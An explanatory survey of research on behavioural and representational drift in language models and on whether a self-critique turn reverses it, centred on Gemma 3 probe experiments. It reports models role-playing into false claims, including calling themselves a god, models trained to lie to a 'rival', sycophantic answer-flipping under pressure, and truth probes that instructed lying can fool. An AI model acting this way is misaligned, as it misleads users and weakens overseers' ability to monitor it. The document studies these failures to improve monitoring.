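# Self-critique in conversation and its effect on a language model's answers and internal representations

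## What a self-critique turn can and cannot change

A large language model is a program that continues text. A chat assistant is a large language model trained further on conversations, so that its continuation of a user's message reads as a reply. After an hour of role play or steady persuasion, an assistant may answer yes to questions that it would answer no to in a new chat. *Behavioural drift* is a change of this kind, in which the model's answers come to differ over a conversation from those it would give in an empty context. The baseline is the *clean context*, a conversation without the material that caused the drift.

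A user who notices the drift can try to correct it by asking the model to review its earlier answers and report what is wrong with them. This exchange is a *critique turn*, and models usually respond with a fluent critique. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) added a critique turn to the end of a scripted conversation about chakras in which the assistant had come to describe itself as a god. In the closing reply, the assistant conceded that its earlier answers had reinforced misleading ideas, and cited examples. Getting such a critique doesn't show that the drift has been undone, and the way a model processes a conversation limits what undoing it could mean.

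### A conversation as one sequence

A language model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source library, describes how software converts the chat into this form. The software stores the chat as a list of messages, each with content and a role (user, assistant, or "system" for standing instructions). A template then combines the messages into one string and adds special markers, such as one that opens the user's turn and another that opens the assistant's. The markers are conventions, and two models built on the same Mistral-7B base use different ones. Either model does much worse with the wrong set. Many templates also add an opening assistant marker at the end, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

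An "earlier answer" is therefore text under an assistant header. The model usually wrote it, but a developer can put any text there, as Lampinen and colleagues did for most of their conversations.

The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout a chat. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods that improve models through written feedback, divides the field by whether the feedback changes the weights. Criticism given while the model is running can redirect one episode but leaves the model unchanged for the next, whereas criticism that developers turn into training data changes the weights and so affects every later conversation. A self-critique turn in a chat is the first kind. It can work only through the text it adds, and its effect ends with the conversation unless a memory system copies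 the critique into a later one.

### Activations, probes and steering

The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector, partly by mixing in information from other tokens. The last layer's vector determines the probabilities for the next token. These vectors are called *activations*, or hidden states, and each token has one at every layer. Because the layers mix in context, the same word has different activations in different conversations.

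Reading a model's activations requires access to the network itself, so the published evidence about internal representations comes from open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Lampinen and colleagues ran their main experiments on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. The largest commercial models may behave differently.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for factuality, Lampinen and colleagues took yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, completed each with "Yes" and with "No", and recorded the activations at the answer token. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate factual from false completions, using 90% of the questions to fit it and the rest to test it. The regression gives a direction in activation space, and an answer whose activations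 lie far along it scores as factual. With the probe fixed, they could put the same question and answer at different points in a conversation and measure how the score changed. *Representational drift* is a change over the conversation in the activations for the same question and answer.

A probe's score correlates with truth, but the two can diverge. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct, then froze it. On Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the score rose after a follow-up message both for answers that became correct and for answers that stayed wrong.

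*Steering* changes the activations instead of reading them. The researcher adds a chosen vector and sees how the output changes, which tests whether that direction has any causal effect. As with probing, a direction found in one context may not work the same way in another. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that pushed Gemma towards "Yes" in an empty context, but after the chakras conversation the same push moved its answers on that topic towards "No".

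### Why a critique leaves the old computation in place

Layers move information between tokens by an operation called attention. For the token at position t, the layer computes a query vector q(t). For every token i it also computes a key k(i) and a value v(i). How well the query matches a key decides how much of that token's value gets through:

output(t) = Σ α(t,i) · v(i), summed over i = 1, …, t

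where the weights α(t,i) are proportional to exp(q(t)·k(i)/√d), d is the length of the key vectors, and the weights for each t add up to one. The important part is where the sum stops. A token draws on itself and on the tokens before it, and never on anything after it. This restriction is the *causal mask*.

Suppose a bad answer occupies positions 500 to 600 and the user's request for a critique begins at 601. In the first layer, the vector at position 550 depends only on tokens 1 to 550. In the second layer, it depends only on the first-layer vectors at positions 1 to 550, none of which depend on later tokens. The same holds at every layer, so a retraction of any length leaves the activations at position 550 unchanged.

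Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that a program can store the keys and values of tokens it has already processed and reuse them for each new token, because later text never changes them. Without this cache, a program would recompute the whole sequence and get the same numbers, apart from rounding differences.

A self-critique turn adds text to the context. The tokens of the user's next question can attend to both the bad answer and the critique, and both influence the reply. The critique may draw attention away from the old answer or change how later layers use it. But in an ordinary attention layer, every earlier token keeps some positive weight, however small, so the old answer remains an input as long as it is in the context.

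The same arrangement may also help the critique itself. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a model reporting on its own answer can use attention to access the internal results it computed while writing that answer, including any it never put into words. An outside reviewer with only the transcript cannot access these results. Barak and colleagues leave open how much this helps, and suggest testing it by comparing a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's.

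Because a critique turn cannot change the earlier activations, "reversing drift" has to mean that the model, asked the same question again after the critique, answers and represents it as it would in the clean context. *Recovery* is movement back towards that clean-context answer and representation, and it is partial when a gap remains. In the chakras experiment, one critique turn only partly restored the representation of on-topic facts.

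### Critique, revision and later answers

People who say that self-critique "worked" may mean any of three things. The critique may have found the real faults. The *revision*, a new answer to the same question given after the critique, may be better than the original. Or the *later answers*, replies to further questions asked after the critique, may have improved. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

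A model can critique its answer accurately without improving it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to write a separate report on its last answer, with the report rewarded only for honesty. In one example, the user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model missed the counts but still wrote the required numbers in brackets after its sentences. In its report, the model correctly said that the letter had failed the constraint, but the letter did not change. OpenAI says explicitly that such reports reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

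A model's revision can improve its answer even when its critique is wrong. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) read a 52-billion-parameter model's critiques of its own harmful answers and found that many were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. This is probably because the revision request itself told the model to remove harmful content. Their larger models did almost as well when asked to revise without a critique.

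Later answers are the hardest of the three to infer, and they matter most to someone trying to bring a conversation back on course. A critique of the claim that chakras are physical organs may well contain the correction, in which case the revision only has to repeat it. Tran found that wrong short answers often switch to the right one when the user's message contains it, and almost never when the user merely asks again. The chakra critique doesn't contain the answer to a later question about, say, crystals.

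### Four ways of asking

The shortest request, "Are you sure?", does not say that the answer contains a fault. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) describes it as making the model process its previous answer as new input, which is accurate if "process" means that new tokens attend to the old answer. The model may then keep a correct answer, abandon a correct answer, fix a wrong one, or repeat a wrong one. Blunter wordings add pressure without adding information. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), repeating "You are wrong" over nine turns reduced GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on a set of maths questions from 31.5% to a low of 19.1%.

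A self-critique prompt can also cover the whole conversation. Lampinen and colleagues used the wording "review the preceding conversation in full, and report anything problematic with your responses". This includes answers from many turns back, which matters because drift builds up gradually and the last answer may not be the worst. The model has to decide what counts as problematic.

When a critique uses stated criteria, the model doesn't have to decide for itself what counts as a fault. Bai and colleagues asked the model to "identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful", and listed other faults to look for, such as racism and illegality. In OpenAI's reports, the model must list every instruction the answer should have satisfied before judging each in turn. An engineer at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a practical reason for using criteria: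 agents asked to evaluate their own work tended to praise it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre. The model didn't answer consistently when asked whether a web page was beautiful, but it could grade the page against a written set of design principles.

The last form is a notice that the model has been under evaluation, as in "you have been undergoing evaluation". It tells the model what situation it is in without requesting anything, and so may change the role the model goes on to play. Lampinen and colleagues put this notice directly before their request for a review, so their experiment cannot show how much of the result either would have produced alone.

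### Where the practice comes from

Two methods made critique-and-revise a standard technique, though neither was designed to address drift. In one of them, Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues gave prompts designed to draw out harmful answers to a model trained only to be helpful. After each answer, they appended a request for a critique and then a request for a revision, both based on a principle chosen at random from a list of 16. They repeated this to collect four revisions per prompt. The model sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, so they showed it worked examples. They then paired the original prompt with the revised answer, left out the harmful answer and its critique, and trained a new model on the result. In a live conversation, the flawed answer stays in the context while the model writes later turns.

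*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a loop of critique and revision without any training. One model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. All the earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. Across seven tasks the gain averaged about 20 percentage points. Specific feedback mattered a great deal in some tasks. When rewriting a text to reverse its sentiment, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none. On school mathematics the gain was at most 0.2 points, largely because the model could not tell that anything was wrong. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was that everything looked good. The loop ends with the last draft, so the design does not include a later question on another subject.

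In 2026, developers use self-critique mostly inside automated systems. Anthropic describes coding agents that assess their own work before handing it to a separate tester. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) uses a model's scores for its own work as a reward in training.

### The task in order

Applied to a conversation that has drifted, the work runs as follows.

1. Write a set of questions with known answers, some on the topic that went astray and some on unrelated matters, and ask each one in a clean context.
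2. Ask the same questions at the end of the drifted conversation, each in its own copy, so that no answer influences the next.
3. List the faults in the earlier answers by hand. Then send the critique request and compare the model's report with the list.
4. In one copy, ask for a revision of a faulty answer and check it.
5. In fresh copies that contain the critique but no revision, ask the original questions again and compare the answers with those from the clean context and from the drifted conversation.
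6. If the model's weights are open, record the activations each time the questions are asked and score them all with one fixed probe.
7. If a gap remains, supply new evidence or take the drifted passage out of the context, and ask the questions once more.

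## Measuring how far a conversation has moved the model

Judging how much a critique repaired requires knowing how far the model had drifted before it. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this drift in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. At each point in a conversation, they measured behavioural drift by the share of questions the model answered correctly, and representational drift by a score for how well its activations separated true answers from false ones.

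### Writing and asking the questions

The method needs yes/no questions, and the true answer to half of them must be "Yes". In an unbalanced set, a model that had started agreeing with everything could look accurate, and a probe could do well by distinguishing the words "Yes" and "No". Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write questions on each topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand.

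Some of the questions are generic: the conversation should not affect their answers. These cover basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). The rest concern the topic of the conversation, for example "Do you experience qualia?" after a discussion of whether the model is conscious. (Qualia are subjective experiences, such as what it is like to see red.) The generic questions serve as a control. If scores fall on both kinds of question, the long context may have made the model or the probe less reliable in general. If scores fall only on the topic questions, the content of the conversation is the more likely cause.

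Lampinen and colleagues asked each question in a new user message, first with no preceding conversation and then after each successive turn (one user message and its reply). They supplied both the "Yes" and the "No" themselves, so the measurement doesn't depend on which one the model would have chosen, and it covers answers the model would never give. One weakness is that the question becomes part of the context, so they cannot rule out that asking it shifts the activations to some extent.

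### Why the training set includes "opposite day"

The probe is a logistic regression, which gives each answer a score

φ = w · h + b

where h is the vector of activations at the "Yes" or "No" token. The fitting procedure chooses the weights w and the constant b so that true answers tend to score above zero and false answers below it. The vector has thousands of entries, and with that many weights to adjust, a regression can latch on to quirks of a small question set. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, limits this.

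Lampinen and colleagues first fitted the probe to generic questions in an empty context, where it cleanly separated true from false answers to questions it had not seen. They then tested it on a short exchange in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The exchange includes two examples, one of which is a reply that puts the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as the instruction required. The probe's scores also reversed, so that it scored false answers as factual. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

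The regression may have been tracking the answer the model is expected to give, rather than the true one. It was fitted in an empty context, where the two are the same, so it could not separate them. On opposite day they differ, because the model is expected to give the false answer. It is also possible that the model had reorganised how it represents truth, but this is a less simple explanation.

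Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this confusion "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only on ally conversations then scored 0.006 on rival conversations. The score is an AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen pair of opposite cases in the right order. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 is complete reversal. A second probe, fitted on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. This probe had about twice as much training data and may have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, the first probe's near-zero score did not mean that the model had lost the information.

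Lampinen and colleagues dealt with the problem in a similar way. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set but still labelled answers by whether they were actually true. The expected answer in these examples is the false one, so a direction that tracks expected behaviour no longer fits the labels, and the regression has to find one that works in both settings. Their main results on longer conversations use this more robust probe.

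*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea. It tested a range of earlier truth and deception probes on three models, including Gemma 3 27B. In one test, the instructions required square brackets, but the correct answer was written "(13)" and the wrong one "[11]", so only the wrong answer followed the instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, and the exception scored below chance on other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe partly on questions with an instruction to answer falsely, and it scored 1.000. That score is unsurprising, because they had designed the training data to separate truth from obedience. A better test placed true and false answers under a persona such as a flat-earther, and the new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for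 the most similar earlier one. However, all these tests used single-turn prompts, and a long conversation may confuse a probe in other ways.

### The factuality margin

The *factuality margin* condenses the scores for a set of questions into one number:

margin = Σ [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)], summed over all questions q

A positive margin means that true answers score higher overall. A negative one means that true and false answers have swapped sides.

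Every term is a difference, so the constant b cancels out, as does any shift that moves both answers equally. In the consciousness conversation, for example, all of Gemma's answers moved somewhat towards the "non-factual" side, but that movement alone would have left the margin unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also uses differences, because a probe trained on plain text kept its direction on chat-formatted text but its scores had a different offset.

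The margin grows with the number of questions, so comparing sets of different sizes requires dividing by that number. One strongly separated question can also hide another that has flipped. A margin near zero can mean that the true and false answers have moved closer together or that they now differ along a direction the probe does not measure. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) examines these possibilities separately by comparing the angle and length of a statement's "truth vector" with and without context in four models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

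The following example uses two questions and **invented scores**.

| Question and answer | Clean context | After the drift | After a critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can a surgeon find a chakra?" No (true) | +1.5 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| "Can a surgeon find a chakra?" Yes (false) | −1.0 | +4.0 | +1.0 |
| *Difference* | *+2.5* | *−7.0* | *−2.0* |
| "Do chakras lack scientific support?" Yes (true) | +1.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
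| "Do chakras lack scientific support?" No (false) | −0.5 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| *Difference* | *+1.5* | *−5.0* | *+1.0* |
| **Margin** | **+4.0** | **−12.0** | **−1.0** |

After the critique, the question about scientific support is back on the right side, but the question about surgeons is not, and the total is still slightly negative.

### The recovered share

To express how much of the lost ground a critique won back, divide the improvement by the size of the drift:

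recovered share = (margin after critique − drifted margin) / (clean margin − drifted margin)

A share of 0 means that nothing changed, and a share of 1 means that the margin fully returned to its clean-context value. In the example, the share is (−1 − (−12)) / (4 − (−12)) = 11/16, or about 69%, but the false answers still score higher than the true ones.

The recovered share that brings the margin back to zero is −(drifted margin) / (clean margin − drifted margin), which here is 12/16, or 75%. This break-even share is 50% if the drifted margin is as far below zero as the clean margin was above it, and higher if the drifted margin is further below. The recovered share therefore needs to be reported with the margin itself. Lampinen and colleagues plot margins and don't compute this ratio, but in their chakras experiment, the margin on chakra questions rose substantially after the added critique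 turn and was still not above zero.

All three margins in the ratio have to come from the same probe and the same questions. The clean margin should be clearly positive, or there is no correct starting point to return to. If the model barely drifted, the denominator is close to zero and small random differences produce absurd percentages. The same formula works with accuracy in place of the margin. Behaviour and representation can recover by different amounts, so it is worth calculating both.

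### What two conversations did to Gemma

Lampinen and colleagues measured Gemma over two longer conversations, a previously published exchange about whether the model is conscious and the chakras role play. They report the following accuracies for Gemma 3 27B, with opposite day for comparison.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
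| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

On chakra questions, Gemma's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0%, meaning it gave the false answer every time. Confusion alone would not explain this, because the questions were balanced, and guessing or answering "Yes" to everything would have scored about 50%. After the consciousness conversation, accuracy fell less, from 86.4% to 36.4%. Accuracy on general facts stayed at 95% after both conversations, so the damage was mostly confined to the topic discussed.

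The identity questions are an exception. The method counts them as generic, but accuracy on them fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, in which the assistant ends up describing itself as a god. They are a poor control for a conversation that changes how the model describes itself. It is safer to score them separately, or to use only facts unrelated to the conversation.

The consciousness figures are uncertain for a different reason. The scoring treats a denial as the factual answer to questions like "Do you experience qualia?", which is open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues included the more extreme chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

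The margins followed the same pattern as the answers. In both conversations, the margin on generic questions stayed roughly where it had started, while the margin on topic questions fell below zero. This happened even with the sturdier probe, which was trained on opposite day, and a probe trained without it gave similar results. Training on opposite day keeps a probe from confusing what is true with what an explicit instruction demands, but it doesn't make the probe stable over a long conversation in which nobody has told the model to answer falsely. Whether the flip is a change of belief or only a change of role is a separate dispute.

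Both conversations were *off-policy*, meaning that their text was written elsewhere and placed in the tested model's context. The consciousness exchange came from earlier research, with the names changed so that the assistant was called Gemma, and another language model wrote the chakras script. To check whether this mattered, Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma and let it write its own replies (*on-policy*). They repeated the user's messages as closely as they could, making small changes only where Gemma's replies required them. The topic margin flipped in a similar way. This is convenient for measuring drift, because a fixed transcript takes less work to replay and is the same each time. But they tested only the consciousness conversation this way, and not the chakras role play.

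### Layers, model sizes and other models

Measuring the shift also requires choosing a layer. Lampinen and colleagues chose the one where the probe did best on held-out generic questions, tested in an empty context, in an opposite-day context and after the conversations they were studying. This choice favours layers where the probe keeps working on generic questions, so it may make the generic margin look more stable than it is. It probably does not explain the flip on topic questions. When they repeated the analysis layer by layer, the flip appeared about as soon as the probe could detect factuality, around layers 24 to 26, and remained fairly consistent in later layers.

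Other work shows why measuring at a single layer is risky. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". On Llama 3.1 8B, probes at layers 4 to 10 were close to perfect on new statements of the same form but almost completely wrong on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". These probes had learned something closer to the wording than to the truth. Probes at the middle layers did not have this problem. A set of questions phrased only in the affirmative would not have revealed the difference.

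In the closest thing to a replication of the opposite-day experiment, the result also depended on the layer. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, told models either to be honest or to lie, and computed a separate factuality direction for each condition at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions were roughly parallel in early layers, at right angles in the middle and nearly opposite towards the end. The pattern held across a wide range of wordings of the instruction to lie, and also appeared when models were told to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. Yang and colleagues describe the model as first retrieving the fact and then transforming it to follow the instruction.

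An earlier layer could therefore give a clearly positive margin while a later layer gives a reversed one on the same prompt. This differs from the chakras result, where Lampinen and colleagues saw the flip in essentially every layer they could read. The long conversation may have affected an earlier stage of processing than a one-line instruction does. But the models and probing methods also differ, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

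Model size made a difference too. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 flipped on both conversations, somewhat more weakly than the 27-billion version, while the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Small models may resist drift, or they may be worse at using a long context. Lampinen and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

Outside the Gemma family, they reproduced only the opposite day result. On Qwen3 14B, the factuality and ethics scores both flipped, with more noise. They could not run the consciousness test because Qwen scored 52.2% on those questions in an empty context, which is no better than guessing and gives no clean baseline for measuring drift. Neither Yang and colleagues nor von Klinski and colleagues replayed long conversations, so the evidence that a topic margin flips during a conversation comes from Gemma 3 and a small number of scripts.

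### How the measurement can mislead

Methods that find the truth direction without labels can be unreliable after a long conversation. One such method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), published by Burns and colleagues in 2022, looks for a direction along which the scores for "Yes" and "No" to the same question behave consistently, as the probabilities of opposite claims should. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times at Gemma's middle layer and kept the 70 runs that correctly classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions in an empty context. After a long conversation, these runs showed much the same flip on topic questions, but many also fell below chance on the generic questions, which serve as the control. In those cases, a researcher can't tell drift on the topic from a failure of the method.

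Refitting the probe at each stage can also mislead, so a before-and-after comparison should keep the probe fixed. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different system prompts for the secret-bit game. With a new probe for each prompt, scores on rival conversations ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which made it look as if some prompts had inverted the model's representation of the truth. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all the prompts. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same trials, although both had scored perfectly on held-out ally conversations.

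A frozen probe can also become unreliable, because what its score measures may change during the conversation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC of the frozen probe Tran used dropped from 0.848 to 0.649 after the user argued for a wrong answer, because the score had begun to track the answer the model kept. That explanation held up on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and, with some corrections to the data, for Llama 3 8B, but not for four other models.

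Probes for other concepts have the same problem. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes on single questions to detect when a prompt lacks the information needed to answer it. In multi-turn conversations, where the user supplied the information piece by piece, these probes scored between 0.20 and 0.55 at the middle and late layers of three of four models. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but a simple classifier based on the words in the user's messages did just as well. A score below chance can therefore come from the change of format alone. Lampinen and colleagues can partly rule this out, because their frozen probe still sorted generic facts correctly at the same point in the same conversation. Anyone repeating the measurement should check the margin on generic facts first, and distrust the topic margin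 if the generic one has collapsed.

Including opposite-day examples did not make steering reliable either. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a direction on generic questions, in both an empty context and opposite day, to predict at the token just before the answer whether the true answer was "Yes". Steering with this direction pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on chakra questions in an empty context, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. On consciousness questions, it pushed the same way before and after the conversation, so a direction that passes the test on one long conversation may fail on another. The experiment also does not show that the factuality margin influences what the model says, because the margin comes from activations at the answer token, when the answer is already in place, and the steering used a different direction at an earlier position.

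## What one critique turn did to the internal representation of facts

Lampinen and colleagues ran one direct test of whether a self-critique undoes representational drift, a short follow-up in the appendix of their paper that used the chakras conversation and Gemma 3 27B. By the end of that conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly and the factuality margin on those questions was negative. They then added one more exchange and measured again.

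### The added exchange

The user's message includes both the evaluation notice and the request to review the whole conversation, and the assistant criticises its own answers in reply. Lampinen and colleagues then ask the chakra and generic questions again, so they are testing the assistant's later answers, not revisions of its earlier ones.

It is unclear whether Gemma wrote the critique. Lampinen and colleagues describe "the model" as replying, which could mean that Gemma generated the text. But they attribute all the conversations, apart from a few listed exceptions, to a model from Google's Gemini family, and the critique is not among the exceptions. If Gemini wrote it, the experiment measures how Gemma's activations respond to a competent critique placed under the assistant header, but not whether Gemma would have produced such a critique. Their on-policy check on the consciousness conversation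 suggests that authorship has little effect on drift, but they did not run a similar check for correction.

### Partial recovery, and a side effect

After the critique, the margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not rise above zero, the chance level. Lampinen and colleagues plot the margins without stating their values, so the recovered share is unknown.

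They also give no accuracy for the chakra questions after the critique, so Gemma might by then have answered many of them correctly, or still none. Someone deciding whether to continue a conversation would need that accuracy more than the margin.

The shift took a single exchange, after a long conversation that had moved steadily the other way. Lampinen and colleagues had seen larger, equally fast swings when Gemma argued both sides of a debate about its own consciousness. They interpret both results as the model changing roles rather than changing what it knows. However, taking on a role doesn't always move a truth probe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompts that made Llama 3.3 70B speak as a historical figure changed its statements but hardly changed its probe scores.

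The critique turn was meant to correct the model, but it also shrank the margin on generic questions, which Lampinen and colleagues had not expected. The entire conversation about chakras before it had left this margin roughly unchanged. Accuracy on these questions stayed almost the same, at 94.8%.

### How a margin can shrink while accuracy holds

Suppose there are 20 generic questions, with invented scores. Before the critique, the true answer outscores the false one by 4 points on 19 questions, and the false answer leads by 2 points on the last. The margin is the total of the true answer's leads minus the false answer's lead, or 19 × 4 − 2 = 74. After the critique, each of the 19 leads falls to 2 points and the last question is unchanged, so the margin is 19 × 2 − 2 = 36. The margin more than halves because it depends on the size of each lead. The number of correct answers depends only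 on which answer leads, so it stays at 19 out of 20, or 95%.

The reported accuracy is also based on the model's output rather than the probe. If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.99 to 0.70, the model still prefers that answer and accuracy does not change. The output could even stay exactly the same while the probe's scores move closer together, because the probe reads one direction at one layer and the output may depend on others. An accuracy of 94.8% therefore does not rule out harm from the critique on unrelated subjects. Output probabilities would be a more sensitive measure, as would harder questions, where the model is closer to changing its answer.

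### Whether self-criticism lowered the model's confidence

Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing the critic of one part of its behaviour may make the model less confident in its later answers, which could explain the side effect. They did not test this hypothesis and leave it for future work.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support for the hypothesis. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, they found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview give much more weight to advice that contradicts their answer than to advice that agrees with it. But this finding concerns doubt about the challenged answer. For the hypothesis to hold, doubt about chakras would have to spread to unrelated facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

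Self-critique does not reliably lower a model's confidence, even on the questions it covers. In *CritiCal*, Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models reassess their reasoning, answers and stated confidence over five rounds. The Llama model became less confident on all the test sets, while the Qwen model became more confident.

A direct test would have to measure confidence after the critique, and the result may depend on the measure. Tran compared four on the same replies from Qwen2.5-7B:

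- the confidence the model stated when asked for a number;
- the likelihood it gave to the words of its answer;
- the score of a frozen probe;
- the probability it gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was true.

When the user simply asked Qwen2.5-7B again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while likelihood rose by 0.14, the probe's score rose by 0.15 and the last measure barely changed. No other model showed this exact pattern, but the measures disagreed on other models too. A drop in Gemma's probe margin is therefore weak evidence that its confidence fell in any other sense.

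True and false answers may instead have stayed as far apart as before, but along a different direction. A frozen probe measures only the part of the separation along its own direction. If the separation was initially aligned with the probe and then turned by an angle θ, the margin would fall to cos θ times its old value. A 60° turn would halve the margin without any loss of information.

Instructions can rotate directions in this way. Poulis and colleagues trained one set of probes on plain factual statements and another on the same statements with a request to judge whether they were correct. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two sets of directions were almost at right angles for simple facts in the early and middle layers. A critique also involves judging correctness, so it might rotate the direction in Gemma. The effect could well be smaller there, because Gemma was answering yes/no questions both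 before and after the critique, and Poulis and colleagues found that differently worded requests to judge correctness gave closely aligned directions.

Refitting the probe after the critique would help show whether the representation of truth rotated or true and false answers became less separated. The new probe should be trained on some of the generic questions and tested on the rest, alongside the frozen probe. If true and false answers are as far apart along the new direction as they were along the old one before the critique, the representation has rotated without weakening. These distances should be measured between the activations themselves, because a refitted regression can put its scores on a different scale.

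### What else changed in the same exchange

The added exchange included a statement that the model was under evaluation, made the assistant criticise itself, ended a long role play, and probably put correct information about chakras into the context. Any of these could have moved the margins. Separating their effects would require more copies of the conversation, each ending in a different exchange of similar length.

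| Added exchange | Evaluation notice | Self-criticism | Correct facts on chakras | Break with the role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critique as Lampinen and colleagues ran it | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The same request and reply without the notice | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| The notice alone, with a neutral acknowledgement | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| A general admission that some answers were misleading | No | Yes | No | Yes |
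| An encyclopedia passage on chakras, supplied by the user | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A request for a bread recipe, and the recipe | No | No | No | Yes |
| One more turn of the role play | No | No | No | No |

An evaluation notice could affect the activations without visibly affecting the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish standard test questions from real users' messages in six open-weight models. The probes worked better than chance in all six, with a peak AUROC above 0.7. Yet a second model that graded the outputs found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The probes may partly reflect differences in style and subject between test questions and users' messages.

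*Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports a result closer to the one on generic questions. Wording that resembled an exam made answers from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B longer and more hedged but had little effect on how many were correct. Gemma's margin on generic questions could have shrunk for a similar reason, because of the notice and not the critique. Running the critique without the notice would test this, and running the notice alone would show whether it can move either margin.

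Tran's experiments on short trivia questions separate the effect of criticism from the effect of information. When Qwen2.5-7B was told that its answer seemed wrong, without being offered another, it corrected 12 wrong answers out of 200 questions and changed 71 right answers to wrong ones. Stating the right answer without criticism led it to correct 57, and adding the criticism raised this only to 65. If Gemma behaves similarly, the information in the critique could account for much of the recovery of correct facts on chakra questions.

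Yes/no questions make the two harder to separate. Telling a model that its "Yes" was wrong reveals the answer, so a critique that cites specific mistakes supplies the correct facts even if it never states them. The admission in the table therefore has to stay general. Researchers could also run a simpler check, without any new conversation, by splitting the chakra questions into those whose answers follow from the critique and those whose answers don't. If only the first group showed recovery, that would suggest Gemma was mostly reusing the critique's content.

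The general admission and the bread recipe both interrupt the role play and contain no facts about chakras, but only the admission contains self-criticism, so a larger recovery after the admission would suggest that the criticism itself made the difference. The same comparison on generic questions would test part of the confidence hypothesis. If that hypothesis is right, the generic margin should shrink after the admission but not after the recipe. In another copy, the assistant could criticise an unrelated essay by someone else. If this had the same effect as the admission, acting as a critic would be enough, whoever wrote the text.

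If the chakra margin recovered as much after a bread recipe as after the critique, leaving the role play would have been enough to produce the recovery, without the model reviewing its answers. This is a real possibility given Lampinen and colleagues' interpretation that representations follow the role the model is playing.

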